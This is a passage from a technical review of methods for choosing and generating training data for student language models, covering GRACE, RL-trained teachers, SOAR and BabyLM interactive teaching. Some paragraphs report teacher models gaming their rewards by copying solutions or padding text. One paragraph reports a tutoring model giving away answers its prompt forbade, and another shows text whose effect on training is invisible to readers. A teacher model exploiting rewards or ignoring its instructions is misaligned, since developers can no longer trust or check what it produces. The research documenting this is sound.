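rank-surprisal ratio = average rank / average surprisal,

and lower is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 10 per cent and only one other token is more probable. The ratio for that token is 2/2.3, or 0.87. For a top-ranked token with a probability of 90 per cent, it is 1/0.105, or 9.5. For a token in 500th place with a probability of 0.01 per cent, it is 500/9.2, or 54. The ratio is therefore lowest for tokens that the student would seldom produce but that are near the top of its list. Its rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86 in strength over the five students.

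### Scores based on the student's gradients

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, score a teacher by how its answers would move the student's weights. Their method, GRACE, takes 512 questions with four answers each and calculates the student's gradient for every answer. It compresses each gradient to 512 numbers and multiplies it by the logarithm of the answer's length, to correct for the length bias that Xia and colleagues also met in LESS. It then splits the questions into ten parts and scores each part against the other nine:

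GRACE is an average over answers. Each answer's value is the sum, over all directions, of its squared gradient in that direction divided by how common that direction is in the other nine parts.

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose 90 per cent of the gradients in the other parts point in one direction and 10 per cent in another. A gradient of length 1 adds about 1.1 to the score if it points in the common direction and 10 if in the rare one. A low score means that training on the teacher's answers would make small changes to the student that are similar from one question to the next.

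Panigrahi and colleagues tested 15 teachers at eight settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the student's final accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the student's initial loss on the answers and 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy. The teacher that GRACE chose produced a student 0.3 points below the best result, while the most accurate teacher's student was 7.7 points below. GRACE's advantage was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter student on MATH, a set of competition problems, where its choice led to a gap of 3.9 points and the most accurate teacher to a gap of 5.9. Influence scores, adapted to compare teachers, did not strongly predict the student's accuracy.

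Like GRAPE, GRACE favors repetitive text. Text that repeats itself becomes easy to predict, so its gradients shrink and the score looks good even if the student learns little. GRACE also rates whole teachers, and Panigrahi and colleagues left choosing an answer for each question to later work.

Hu and colleagues do choose separately for each question, using a method called student-centric answer sampling. It estimates how large a gradient an answer would produce without calculating any gradients:

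cost = (1 − λ) × (answer loss)² × (similarity within the answer) + λ × (answer loss) × (question loss) × (similarity between answer and question).

Each loss is an average over tokens. The similarities compare the student's final hidden states, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The method sorts the correct answers to a question by score, divides them into five groups and draws one answer at random from the group with the lowest scores. Always taking the answer with the lowest score worked less well, probably because the estimates are noisy. After a round of training, the method scores the answers again with the updated student.

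Hu and colleagues used maths answers from 30 teachers to train Qwen 2.5 7B. The model averaged 60.3 on six tests with the new method, 56.8 with GRACE and 46.9 with the rank-surprisal ratio. The new method also worked best for students with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Choosing by perplexity gave an average of only 31.5, but this is poor evidence against GRAPE. The cost formula contains the square of the answer loss, so low-cost answers should mostly have low perplexity too. Yet the ranking by perplexity correlated at −0.84 with the ranking by actual gradient size, while the ranking by cost correlated at +0.84. Hu and colleagues tried selecting both low and high values of such scores, so the reported result may come from choosing high-perplexity answers.

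*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to choose a teacher without any solutions from it. Each teacher rewords a sample of problems in at most 100 tokens. The rephrasing loss is the untrained student's average loss on these rewordings, and Jin and colleagues choose the teacher with the lowest. In a test with 1,000 maths questions, teachers with a higher rephrasing loss produced worse students. They suggest that familiar wording lets the student learn the solution rather than a new way of writing.

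The same paper also uses high loss to pick out difficult problems to keep, but this difficulty score compares problems answered by the same teacher, whereas rephrasing loss compares teachers on the same problems. Jin and colleagues also calculate the difficulty score after deliberately altering the student's weights. One weakness of rephrasing loss is that a teacher that copied each problem word for word would get an excellent score, however bad its solutions were.

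### Small students and large ones

In August 2026, Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, reported that the best choice depends on the student and on how long it trains. Two teachers answered the questions in a set of 12,000 maths problems. For each question, one copy of the student trained on the answer it had found most probable, and another on the one it had found least probable. The scores below are averages over ten tests:

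| Student | One pass, most probable | One pass, least probable | Five passes, most probable | Five passes, least probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| 3B | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| 4B | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass through the data, every student did better with probable answers. After five passes, the gap had narrowed for all of them and reversed for the two largest. The narrowing is much clearer than the reversals, which are only 1.0 and 1.5 points. Each score is also the best of up to 20 checkpoints, picked separately for each test, which makes small differences less reliable. The students also differ in more than size. For example, the 7B model specialises in maths, and the 4B and 8B models are from a newer generation than the others.

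Dang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on linear classifiers. If w₀ is the student's starting weights and w* the teacher's, training ends at

w₀ + P(w* − w₀),

where P keeps only the part of the gap that the data reveals and the student can represent. Improbable answers may reveal more of what the teacher knows, but a small student may be unable to represent it. In their experiments, the 1.5B student often fell into repeating itself after training on improbable answers, and its own answers became no more probable under the teacher. Language models aren't linear classifiers, so the formula is at best an analogy.

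### What reconciles the results

Neither long solutions nor a mix of teachers alone makes GRAPE's score fail. Zhang and colleagues mixed several teachers successfully, but with short answers. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with long solutions from one teacher. QwQ 32B writes several versions of the next few thousand tokens, and the student's perplexity determines which version QwQ continues from. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the results averaged 34.9 on five maths tests, compared with 29.0 for ordinary distillation. The student first needed brief training on 3,000 of the teacher's solutions, without which it averaged only 29.1.

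The clearest failures occur when solutions are long and come from different teachers. Two solutions can then differ in probability mainly because one teacher repeats itself more. Solutions from a single teacher share the same habits, so differences in probability are more likely to reflect the reasoning. Rephrasing loss fits this pattern because 100 tokens leave little room for repetition.

The student's size may explain more of the disagreement. The student that He and colleagues used was the same size as the one that gained most from probable answers in the August study. In the experiment by Just and colleagues, choosing the most probable whole solutions worked slightly better than random selection for the 7B student and worse for the 32B student.

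Three results remain hard to explain:

- If large students benefit from unfamiliar answers, the 32B student should have done well on solutions with improbable steps, but these gave it the worst result of the four selection rules. Training it on the least probable whole solutions would show whether the difference lies in the student or in the way of scoring.
- Local scoring ranked three teachers correctly but failed with six. There are only six ways to order three teachers, so a score has a one in six chance of getting the order right by luck.
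- Panigrahi and colleagues found that the student's loss was a weak guide to the best teacher even for short answers, so repetition in long solutions can't be the whole problem.

### Close to the student, or usable by it

All these scores describe how an answer relates to the student before it trains on that answer, but none measures what the student gains. For example, an answer that the student would already write with complete certainty has a learning cost of zero, but the student would learn nothing from it.

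A student's own correct answers are about as close as training data can get to what the student would already write. When He and colleagues trained a student on such answers, it averaged 24.3, compared with 29.0 from ordinary distillation. Closeness alone therefore doesn't make training data good. But choosing the teacher's solutions that were more familiar to the student did help, perhaps because they contained something new in a form the student could absorb.

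*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this ability more directly, by revealing part of a correct solution and counting how often the student finishes it. Suppose a student solves a problem 5 per cent of the time unaided, 60 per cent of the time after seeing the first third of one solution, and 10 per cent after seeing the first third of another. The student can evidently build on the first solution's opening, even if it would almost never have written that opening itself.

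An experiment could use this measure to separate closeness from usability. It would take many correct solutions of similar length from one teacher and sort them by their probability under the student and by how much their opening raises its success rate. The revealed part would have to stop before the answer appears. Separate copies of the student would then train on each of these four sets, with the same questions and the same number of tokens:

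| | Opening helps a lot | Opening helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Probable solution | A | B |
| Improbable solution | C | D |

The most important comparison is between B and C. Students trained on B should do better if closeness is what helps, and students trained on C should do better if usability is. The exam should consist of new problems that the student could rarely solve before training, because on problems it already solves half the time, it can improve just by becoming more consistent. The experiment would also need to include at least two sizes of student and both short and long training, since the August results suggest that C might overtake B only in a large student that trains for long enough.

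A further test could reword the solutions in C to resemble the student's own writing while keeping every step of the method. If the results improved, unfamiliar wording was part of the obstacle. If the student assigned the reworded solutions a much higher probability but the results stayed the same, its difficulty was more likely with the method itself.

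## Training a teacher to write explanations and problems

With GRAPE, GRACE and the other scores for fitting answers to a student, developers rank text that a model has already written. They can also use such a score as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train the teacher to write text that scores well. The teacher may then produce better material than any existing pool contains. But it will learn to write whatever gets a high reward, so a flaw in the score can do more harm here than in ranking.

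Some rewards take less compute because the student's weights stay fixed. The program shows the student the teacher's text and records the probability the student assigns to certain tokens, or whether it answers a question correctly. A student-progress reward instead measures how much a student's exam score improves after training on the teacher's text. This is much closer to what the developer wants, but every reward requires a training run.

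Early work on explanations between language models trained neither the teacher nor the student. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) put the teacher's explanations into the student's prompt and limited how many questions the teacher could explain. The teacher chose questions by predicting how much each explanation would raise the student's confidence in the right answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the student scored 58 per cent with its own explanations, 63 per cent when the teacher explained every question, and 71 per cent when the teacher explained only the 40 per cent with the largest predicted benefit. However, that ranking used the correct answers. Without them, the gain was at most two points when the teacher explained 20 per cent of the questions. Tailoring the explanations to the student had a small, statistically insignificant effect.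 In another test, examples with the teacher's explanations raised a student's accuracy on new questions from 55 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the same kind of examples without explanations. A teacher set up to mislead could also reduce a student's accuracy to chance.

### Explaining a known solution

Developers often collect explanations from a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, with a reward for each right answer. A small model that never finds the right answer learns nothing useful from this training. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoided this problem by giving the teacher the solution as well as the question. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher only has to write the reasoning that connects the two. The student then trains on the question, the reasoning and the solution, in that order, as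 if someone had solved the problem from scratch.

The reward has two terms, both calculated with a fixed student:

understanding = average log p(solution token) + α × lowest log p(solution token)

surprise = average KL(explanation token) + α × highest KL(explanation token)

reward = understanding − λ × surprise.

For the first term, the student sees the question and the explanation, and the program records the probability the student gives to each token of the correct solution. For the second, the program compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token at every point in the explanation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. Cetin and colleagues set α to 0.01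 and λ to 3.

If the reward consisted only of the first term, the teacher could score highly by copying the solution into the explanation. A student that has just read a solution assigns high probability to the same words, even if it has learned nothing about how to derive it. Tutors that hold a dialogue with the student can similarly raise its score by giving it the answer.

The second term penalises copying. Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 5 = 26, and the explanation opens with the answer, 7. The teacher, which has seen the solution, gives that token a probability of 99 per cent, and the student gives it 1 per cent. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is about 4.5. If the explanation instead opens by subtracting 5 from both sides, the probabilities might be 90 and 60 per cent, and the divergence would be about 0.23. A step that makes sense only to someone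 who already knows the answer therefore reduces the reward much more than a step the student might have taken itself.

One bad step in a long text has little effect on the average divergence. A divergence of 4.5 at one token adds 0.045 to the average in an explanation of 100 tokens, but only 0.00045 in one of 10,000 tokens. The "highest KL" part adds 0.045 in both cases, so the teacher can't reduce it by padding the text around a leap in the argument.

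Cetin and colleagues tested both safeguards by training new teachers without them. Without the surprise term, the teacher learned to copy the solution, and its students averaged 34.1 per cent on three tests, down from 39.2 per cent before training. With the full reward, students averaged 49.5 per cent. Removing only the "lowest" and "highest" parts lowered the average to 47.4 per cent and made the explanations almost twice as long as those in the comparison dataset, with many repeated steps.

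### A small teacher against a very large one

The comparison dataset, Bespoke, contains reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, which another model then cleaned up. Cetin and colleagues' teacher has 7 billion parameters. It explained the same 17,000 or so maths and coding problems, and the students trained with the same settings:

| Student | Examples | Explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
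|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Bespoke | 13.3 | 80.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| 7B | 1,000 | 7B teacher | 20.0 | 80.4 | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | Bespoke | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 7B teacher | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 32B | None | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| 32B | 1,000 | Bespoke | 46.7 | 92.6 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
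| 32B | 1,000 | 7B teacher | 60.0 | 94.0 | 60.1 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | Bespoke | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 7B teacher | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's students did better on every test in every setting, including students more than four times the teacher's size. The size of the advantage is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, and each student answered each one once, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In the 32B comparison with 1,000 examples, four AIME problems account for 4.4 of the 5.8 points between the averages. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7B student trained on the small teacher's explanations scored 34.6 per cent, slightly below the 36.1 per cent of the one trained on Bespoke.

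Before reinforcement learning, the small teacher trained briefly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from the Bespoke dataset. The fixed student that supplied the reward had trained on that dataset too. The results therefore show that a small model can improve on R1's explanations after learning from them, but not that it could have done as well without them.

Cetin and colleagues also checked whether the reward predicts what students learn. Using the teacher from just before reinforcement learning, they generated 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by reward. They trained 16 students, one on the top-ranked explanations, one on the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations alone produced 90 per cent of the gain from Bespoke, so choosing among the teacher's early attempts was enough to get much of the benefit.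 These results are good evidence that the reward ranks explanations well, but weaker evidence that it works as a training target, because reinforcement learning pushes the teacher towards kinds of text that were absent or rare among those 16 attempts.

The teacher transferred without further training to a new task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. Students trained on the teacher's explanations of 16,000 Countdown solutions did better than models trained on Countdown directly by reinforcement learning, the best of which reached about 51 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the students, because they saw worked solutions while the other models received only a reward for correct answers.

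The explanations were also a better starting point for further reinforcement learning. After a round of reinforcement learning on competition maths, the 7B student first trained on the small teacher's explanations averaged 50.5 per cent, and the one first trained on Bespoke averaged 48.3. Cetin and colleagues also trained a teacher of the same size in the usual way, rewarding it for solving problems. A student first trained on that teacher's unedited reasoning ended at 38.6 per cent, slightly below the model's starting score.

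Training the teacher took one machine with eight graphics cards, and Sakana AI, the company behind the method, says the 32B student trained in less than a day on a single machine. More than 90 per cent of the teacher's training time went on generating long explanations, so computing the reward added little time. However, the method needs a correct solution to every problem. The student that supplies the reward also never changes, so explanations suited to it may be too elementary for a student later in training.

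### Rewarding progress on problems the student can't solve

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used the kind of reward that takes more compute. Their method, SOAR, is for a model that has stopped improving because its problems are too hard to give a training signal. Easier problems would help, but the developer may not have any, so SOAR trains a teacher to write them.

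The teacher and the student both start as copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The researchers had this model attempt problems from three collections of competition maths, MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench, and kept only those it got wrong in all 128 attempts. They used half of these for training and half for the final test. The teacher is never shown any of these problems. The researchers give it a list of some areas of mathematics and ask for an original problem with an answer, and nothing checks whether the problem makes sense or the answer is right.

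Training runs as one loop inside another:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems.
2. For each set, four copies of the student train on it by reinforcement learning for ten steps.
3. Each copy then attempts 64 hard problems from the training half. The set's reward is the average accuracy of the four copies minus the accuracy of the student before this training.
4. The teacher's weights change to make the problems in the better sets more probable, and the student goes back to its earlier weights.

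If the student solves one of the 64 hard problems before training and its four copies solve two on average afterward, the set earns 1/64, or about 0.016. When the average reward over three rounds passes 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. The teacher must then find problems that help this stronger student. The program keeps each of these best sets, between 128 and 256 problems in all, and the researchers later used them to train new students.

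"Unsolved in 128 attempts" doesn't mean impossible. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, it will fail 128 times in a row about 28 per cent of the time, and will succeed at least once in 32 new attempts equally often. This is why, as Sundaram and colleagues explain, the untrained model solves some of the test problems. The table gives the percentage of hard test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32:

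| Training problems | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | HARP, 1 attempt | HARP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Hard + saved SOAR problems | 1.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 12.3 |
| Hard + 128 new problems from SOAR teacher | 1.6 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard + 128 from teacher with intrinsic reward | 1.0 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
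| Hard + 128 real MATH problems | 2.1 | 21.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| Hard + all 6,750 real MATH problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 |

The saved problems roughly doubled the number of hard MATH problems that students could solve in 32 attempts. Giving the student four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training, instead of new problems, raised the share solved only from 9.6 to 12.4 per cent. The saved problems also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teacher. Students trained with the problems developed for HARP solved 12.0 per cent in 32 attempts, compared with 6.9 per cent for students trained only on hard problems. The students still failed almost every hard problem on a single attempt.

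After learning to write useful problems, the teacher solved the hard MATH problems no better than the original model did.

### Progress compared with an intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward can be calculated without real problems. In the version Sundaram and colleagues tested, the student attempts each of the teacher's problems 32 times. The reward is 1 minus the student's success rate, or zero if the student never succeeds. A problem the student solves 31 times out of 32 earns 0.03, and one it solves once earns 0.97. The reward therefore favours problems the student can solve but rarely does, whether or not they relate to the hard problems the student needs to solve.

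The intrinsic teachers ended up producing a narrow range of problems. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. In sets of 128, the original model's problems scored 34.9, the SOAR teachers' about 32 to 35, and the intrinsic teachers' only 10.8, so drawing more problems from an intrinsic teacher adds little new material.

SOAR did better on average, but its main advantage seems to be reliability. Of three teachers trained with the intrinsic reward, one produced problems from which students learned almost nothing, while at least one of the others taught quite well. Their students' MATH results had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 3.7 for students of SOAR's teachers, and the averages were only five points apart. With so few teachers, one more failure or success could change the difference in averages a lot.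 Students trained on the original model's problems also did well in some runs and badly in others, so SOAR may mostly have made good problems more common rather than produced a new kind.

### Well-posed problems and wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each problem made sense and whether its answer was correct:

| Problems from | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.6% | 23.2% |
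| Teacher with intrinsic reward | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| Saved SOAR problems | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Only a third of the saved problems had correct answers, and some of the problems made no sense. One was to find the value of x in "f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1)", with 2 given as the answer, though there is no equation to solve. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a student has stopped improving, the coherence of a problem matters more than the correctness of its answer.

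The first half of that conclusion has less support than the second. Students learned less from the intrinsic teachers' problems even though more of the answers were correct, so correctness wasn't enough. But those problems were well-posed about as often as the saved SOAR problems, so well-posedness can't explain the difference in results either. The difference in variety can, and the researchers suggest it as the likely reason. The SOAR teacher's problems were well-posed more often than the original model's, but they were also correct more often, so that comparison can't separate the two effects.

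The wrong answers may also have been harmless rather than useful. If the student never reaches the teacher's wrong answer, all its well-formatted attempts earn nearly the same reward, and the problem hardly changes its weights. Most of the student's improvement may then have come from the third of the problems with correct answers. To find out, we could correct the wrong answers, leave the questions unchanged, and train new students on each version. If the corrected set did no better, the researchers would be right that the wrong answers matter little.

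Bad problems survive partly because SOAR gives all 64 problems in a set the same reward, so a meaningless problem in a good set becomes more likely along with the useful ones. This should even out over many rounds, but a run has only 200.

Each SOAR run took 32 high-end graphics cards for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 card-hours, and included at least 3,200 short student trainings. SOAR makes the most sense where ordinary practice problems don't exist. This much computing is hard to justify for a developer who already has them, since on MATH, 128 real problems chosen at random taught students slightly more than the saved SOAR problems did.

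### Writing problems as programs

A different design keeps the easily computed signal but gets the answers from SymPy, a program that does algebra exactly. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini translate school word problems into SymPy code and then change the code, for example by adding a fraction or a second unknown. SymPy solved the new version, and GPT-5-mini turned it back into a word problem.

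This teacher's instruction improves over several rounds while its weights stay fixed. The instruction starts as little more than "Modify this program". In each round, the student attempts a batch of the new problems, a language model comments on whether they were hard enough and properly constructed, and GPT-5-mini uses the comments to rewrite the instruction. This takes four rounds for a student with 1.5 billion parameters and up to ten for one with 3 billion. The student starts training only after the problems are finished.

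Yeo and colleagues compared this with versions that changed the wording directly, and with versions that kept the simple instruction. These are the 1.5B student's average scores on seven maths tests, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO:

| Training problems | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 51.1 | 51.4 |
| Plus reworded problems, simple instruction | 53.0 | 53.3 |
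| Plus problems changed as code, simple instruction | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| Plus reworded problems, improved instruction | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Plus problems changed as code, improved instruction | 54.3 | 54.7 |

More than half of the gain came from adding new problems. Using the student's feedback and the code together added 1.2 to 1.4 points over the best alternative, but neither helped consistently alone. With the 3B student, the full method scored highest under GRPO, but the reworded problems with an improved instruction did slightly better under PPO. Repeating the process with the updated student raised the 1.5B student's average from 53.9 after the first round to 56.3 after the third.

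A reward for stumping the student also favours problems that are confusing or have wrong answers. SymPy guards against wrong answers, but the word problem may still not match the code. The researchers therefore had GPT-5-mini check the finished problems from every version. Problems written as code and those written in words passed at similar rates, so more accurate answers probably don't explain the advantage of code. Greater variety may explain it. When GPT-5-mini edited the wording directly, a problem about Liza buying butter for cookies stayed about Liza and butter. Translating it into code removed the story, and the new problem was given a different one. On a scale where 0 means that all the variants of a problem have the same embedding, variants written as code averaged 0.37 and those written in words averaged 0.07.

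The method works only for problems that someone can express as code. It may also concentrate on one student's odd mistakes instead of making problems harder in a generally useful way.

### Tracing each example through the student's training

The 64 problems in a SOAR set share one reward because the program measures only the effect of the whole set. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) give each example its own reward, based on its meta-gradient. This is the same measure of an example's effect on the trained student that Engstrom and colleagues used to select data. A single training run on 1,000 examples therefore yields 1,000 rewards.

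To test how much control this gives, the researchers chose strange goals. The teacher rewrote Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, a small older model, trained on the results. In one experiment, the teacher learned to write articles that changed a 21 × 21 block of numbers in GPT-2's output layer so that the signs of the changes formed a QR code. Nobody had told the teacher about the code. The sample they print reads like an ordinary but rather clumsy biographical sentence.

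The method needed a reward that accurately reflected the student's training. With plain gradient descent and one training step, the reward reduces to the influence score g · g′ used for selecting data, and teachers trained with it failed. Teachers succeeded when the reward was calculated using Adam, the optimiser most developers use. Only a teacher whose rewards came from all 96 steps of the student's training produced a perfect copy of a small picture of the number 67, on its second try. For larger students, the researchers had enough computing resources to trace only one step.

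This reward needs a goal that changes smoothly with the student's weights, such as the loss on a set of answers, so the number of problems solved can't be used. The QR code also shows that a teacher can meet its goal through text whose effect no reader would notice, so inspecting the examples isn't enough to establish what they teach.

### Cheaper rewards for questions

*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) again keeps the student fixed while training the teacher, which here writes questions without answers. The student answers each question, and a stronger model gives its preferred next token at each point in the answer. The student later trains on these preferences, so a good question leads it to points where the stronger model can correct it.

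The reward at each position is the disagreement between the two models, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by the total probability that the stronger model gives to the student's own most likely tokens. If the disagreement is 0.5 and the stronger model puts 90 per cent of its probability on those tokens, the position scores 0.45. If the disagreement is 1 but the stronger model puts only 10 per cent there, the position scores 0.1, because the student's training would mostly leave out the tokens that the stronger model rates as likely. The program adds up the scores, then reduces the total for long answers and for questions that resemble others in the batch. Without these reductions, the teacher could get a higher reward by making the student's answers longer or by repeating one successful kind of question.

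A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 25.7 on six maths tests before training. It reached 41.1 when trained on questions from an untrained copy of itself, 43.0 with real questions, and 46.2 with the trained teacher's questions. The stronger model scored 48.4. The untrained copy's questions therefore produced three-quarters of the gain achieved with the trained teacher's.

A developer may be able to benefit from the student's feedback without training the teacher. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a stronger model wrote new examples during the student's training, guided by the student's current state. With the same number of examples, this worked better than writing them all in advance. Simple selection rules from active learning tended to do best, ahead of several more elaborate methods designed for language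 models.

### Choosing a reward

SOAR needed far more computation for each reward than Cetin and colleagues' method. Cetin and colleagues' teacher received about 128,000 rewards, one for each explanation, on eight graphics cards. SOAR's teacher received on the order of a thousand, each shared by 64 problems, on 32 cards. Meta-gradients provide far more information per training run, but they take so much computation that they have so far been used only with small students or very short training.

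With a fixed student, the developer has to anticipate how text could score well without teaching anything. In these experiments, copied solutions, padded explanations, repetitive questions and wrong answers each needed a separate safeguard, and the next teacher may produce a kind of bad text that nobody anticipated. A student-progress reward doesn't need these safeguards, because a copied solution is rewarded only if it improves the student's exam result. But it also rewards material that teaches the exam's format rather than its subject, and it doesn't penalize useless examples that accompany good ones.

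The choice of method may depend on what data the developer already has. Explaining known solutions requires solutions, while SOAR requires only a set of hard problems with answers. If both methods are possible, it makes sense to train the teacher with the reward that takes less compute and check the results by training students. Cetin and colleagues' test with 16 students is a good example to follow because each student took only hours to train, but the developer should repeat it with text from the finished teacher. If the highest-scoring explanations no longer produce the best students, the teacher has started to exploit the reward, and further training will make the problem worse.

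## Teaching by responding to what the student writes

Most of the teachers described so far prepare a lesson without reading the student's writing. A caregiver reacts to what a child says, and several studies since the 2021 road map have tried teachers that do the same, mostly with students about the size of GPT-2. The gains have usually been small or limited to what the teacher rewarded.

### Demonstrations, corrections and scores

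Suppose a student continues "Yesterday the dog" with "goed in the garden". The teacher can demonstrate by writing its own continuation, such as "chased a cat up a tree". It can also correct the student's continuation to "went into the garden", or score it, for example 1 out of 3 for grammar.

A demonstration is good text, but it may not address the student's mistake. A correction keeps most of the student's words, so the two versions differ mostly where the student went wrong. A score applies to the whole sentence without identifying the faulty word, so the student needs many scored attempts to find it.

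The student can train on demonstrations and corrections by ordinary next-token prediction. Developers can also use corrections for preference optimisation, which makes the corrected version more probable relative to the student's original. Learning from scores usually requires reinforcement learning.

A teacher can also comment while the student is still working on an attempt, as in *SocraticPO* (2026). Giving that teacher the right answers made the student worse in most cases. The paper suggests that the teacher may give away parts of the solution even when its prompt forbids this.

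### Learning words from trials and demonstrations

*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* combined demonstrations with scores. The student was an untrained GPT-2, and the teacher was a model of the same design that had already trained for 100,000 steps. Both continued the same five-token opening. Another model, trained on text that the teacher had written at more than 100 stages of its own training, then estimated the stage at which each continuation would normally appear. The reward was

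log(estimated step / student's current step).

With base-10 logarithms, a sentence typical of step 5,000 earns a reward of 1 if the student writes it at step 500 and −1 if the student writes it at step 50,000. After every three steps of ordinary training, the student received one update that included its own attempt, the teacher's demonstration and the demonstration's reward.

The study counted a word as learned when the student's average loss on it had fallen a set part of the way from its highest to its lowest value. These are the results for common words in one of two text collections, converted from logarithms to training steps:

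| Training | Halfway | Average of thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction only | 870 | 1,500 |
| With the student's attempts | 790 | 1,600 |
| With demonstrations | 400 | 1,400 |
| With both | 130 | 890 |

The student's attempts barely helped without demonstrations, but the two together worked much better than demonstrations alone. This advantage disappeared by the end of training, when the student's vocabulary and its results on language-understanding tasks were about the same as with ordinary training.

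The comparison also counts only the student's steps, not the 100,000 steps that produced the teacher. Much of the early gain probably came from the teacher's text. When the researchers kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, the student learned those words more slowly. They also found that students had a better grasp of the words they used more often. They took this as evidence that practice helps, but a student will also use a word more often once it has learned it.

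### The 2025 interaction track

The BabyLM Challenge, in which curricula had done poorly, added a track for interactive teaching in 2025. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) set out the rules in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The student could read at most 100 million words of distinct text, including everything the teacher wrote, and could write another 100 million itself. Participants had to choose the teacher from a short list of models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They could fine-tune the teacher as they liked, but the student could not have access to its weights, hidden states or next-token probabilities, which ruled out token-by-token distillation. The word limit did not cover the teacher's pretraining, and Llama had been pretrained on trillions of words.

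The organisers supplied a baseline that learns from corrections. In each of 20 rounds, a GPT-2 student read the first 256 tokens of passages from the training text and wrote continuations, which Llama revised for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected passages for seven epochs of ordinary training and two of preference optimisation, which favoured Llama's version over the student's.

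The winner, described in *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), used scores. Its student, also a GPT-2, first trained for ten passes over 90 million words of ordinary text. It then wrote short stories, and Llama scored each one.

### How much the teacher added

The challenge averages two results. One is accuracy on language tasks, such as BLiMP, in which a model should give the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair the higher probability. The other is human-likeness, based on measures such as how well the model's loss on each word predicts people's reading times. The row for the winner before teaching is calculated from the task scores that Mayer Martins and colleagues report:

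| Model | Teacher | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | None | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| Correction baseline (GPT-2) | Corrects | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Storytelling winner before teaching (GPT-2) | None | 20.6 | 54.0 | 37.3 |
| Storytelling winner (GPT-2) | Scores | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Best text-only baseline (GPT-BERT) | None | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

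The winner beat plain GPT-2 by 1.4 points, but it had gained about 1.1 of them before Llama was given any stories. Mayer Martins and colleagues had pretrained their student with a different learning rate, batch size and random seed from the organisers' GPT-2. These differences alone seem to have raised the student's human-likeness, mostly on a test of how people turn invented adjectives into nouns. Teaching added about 0.3 points. On the language tasks, the winner still scored below plain GPT-2.

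The correction baseline's 1.1-point lead is equally hard to credit to the teacher, because it also comes entirely from human-likeness and the storytelling student reached the same average without any teaching.

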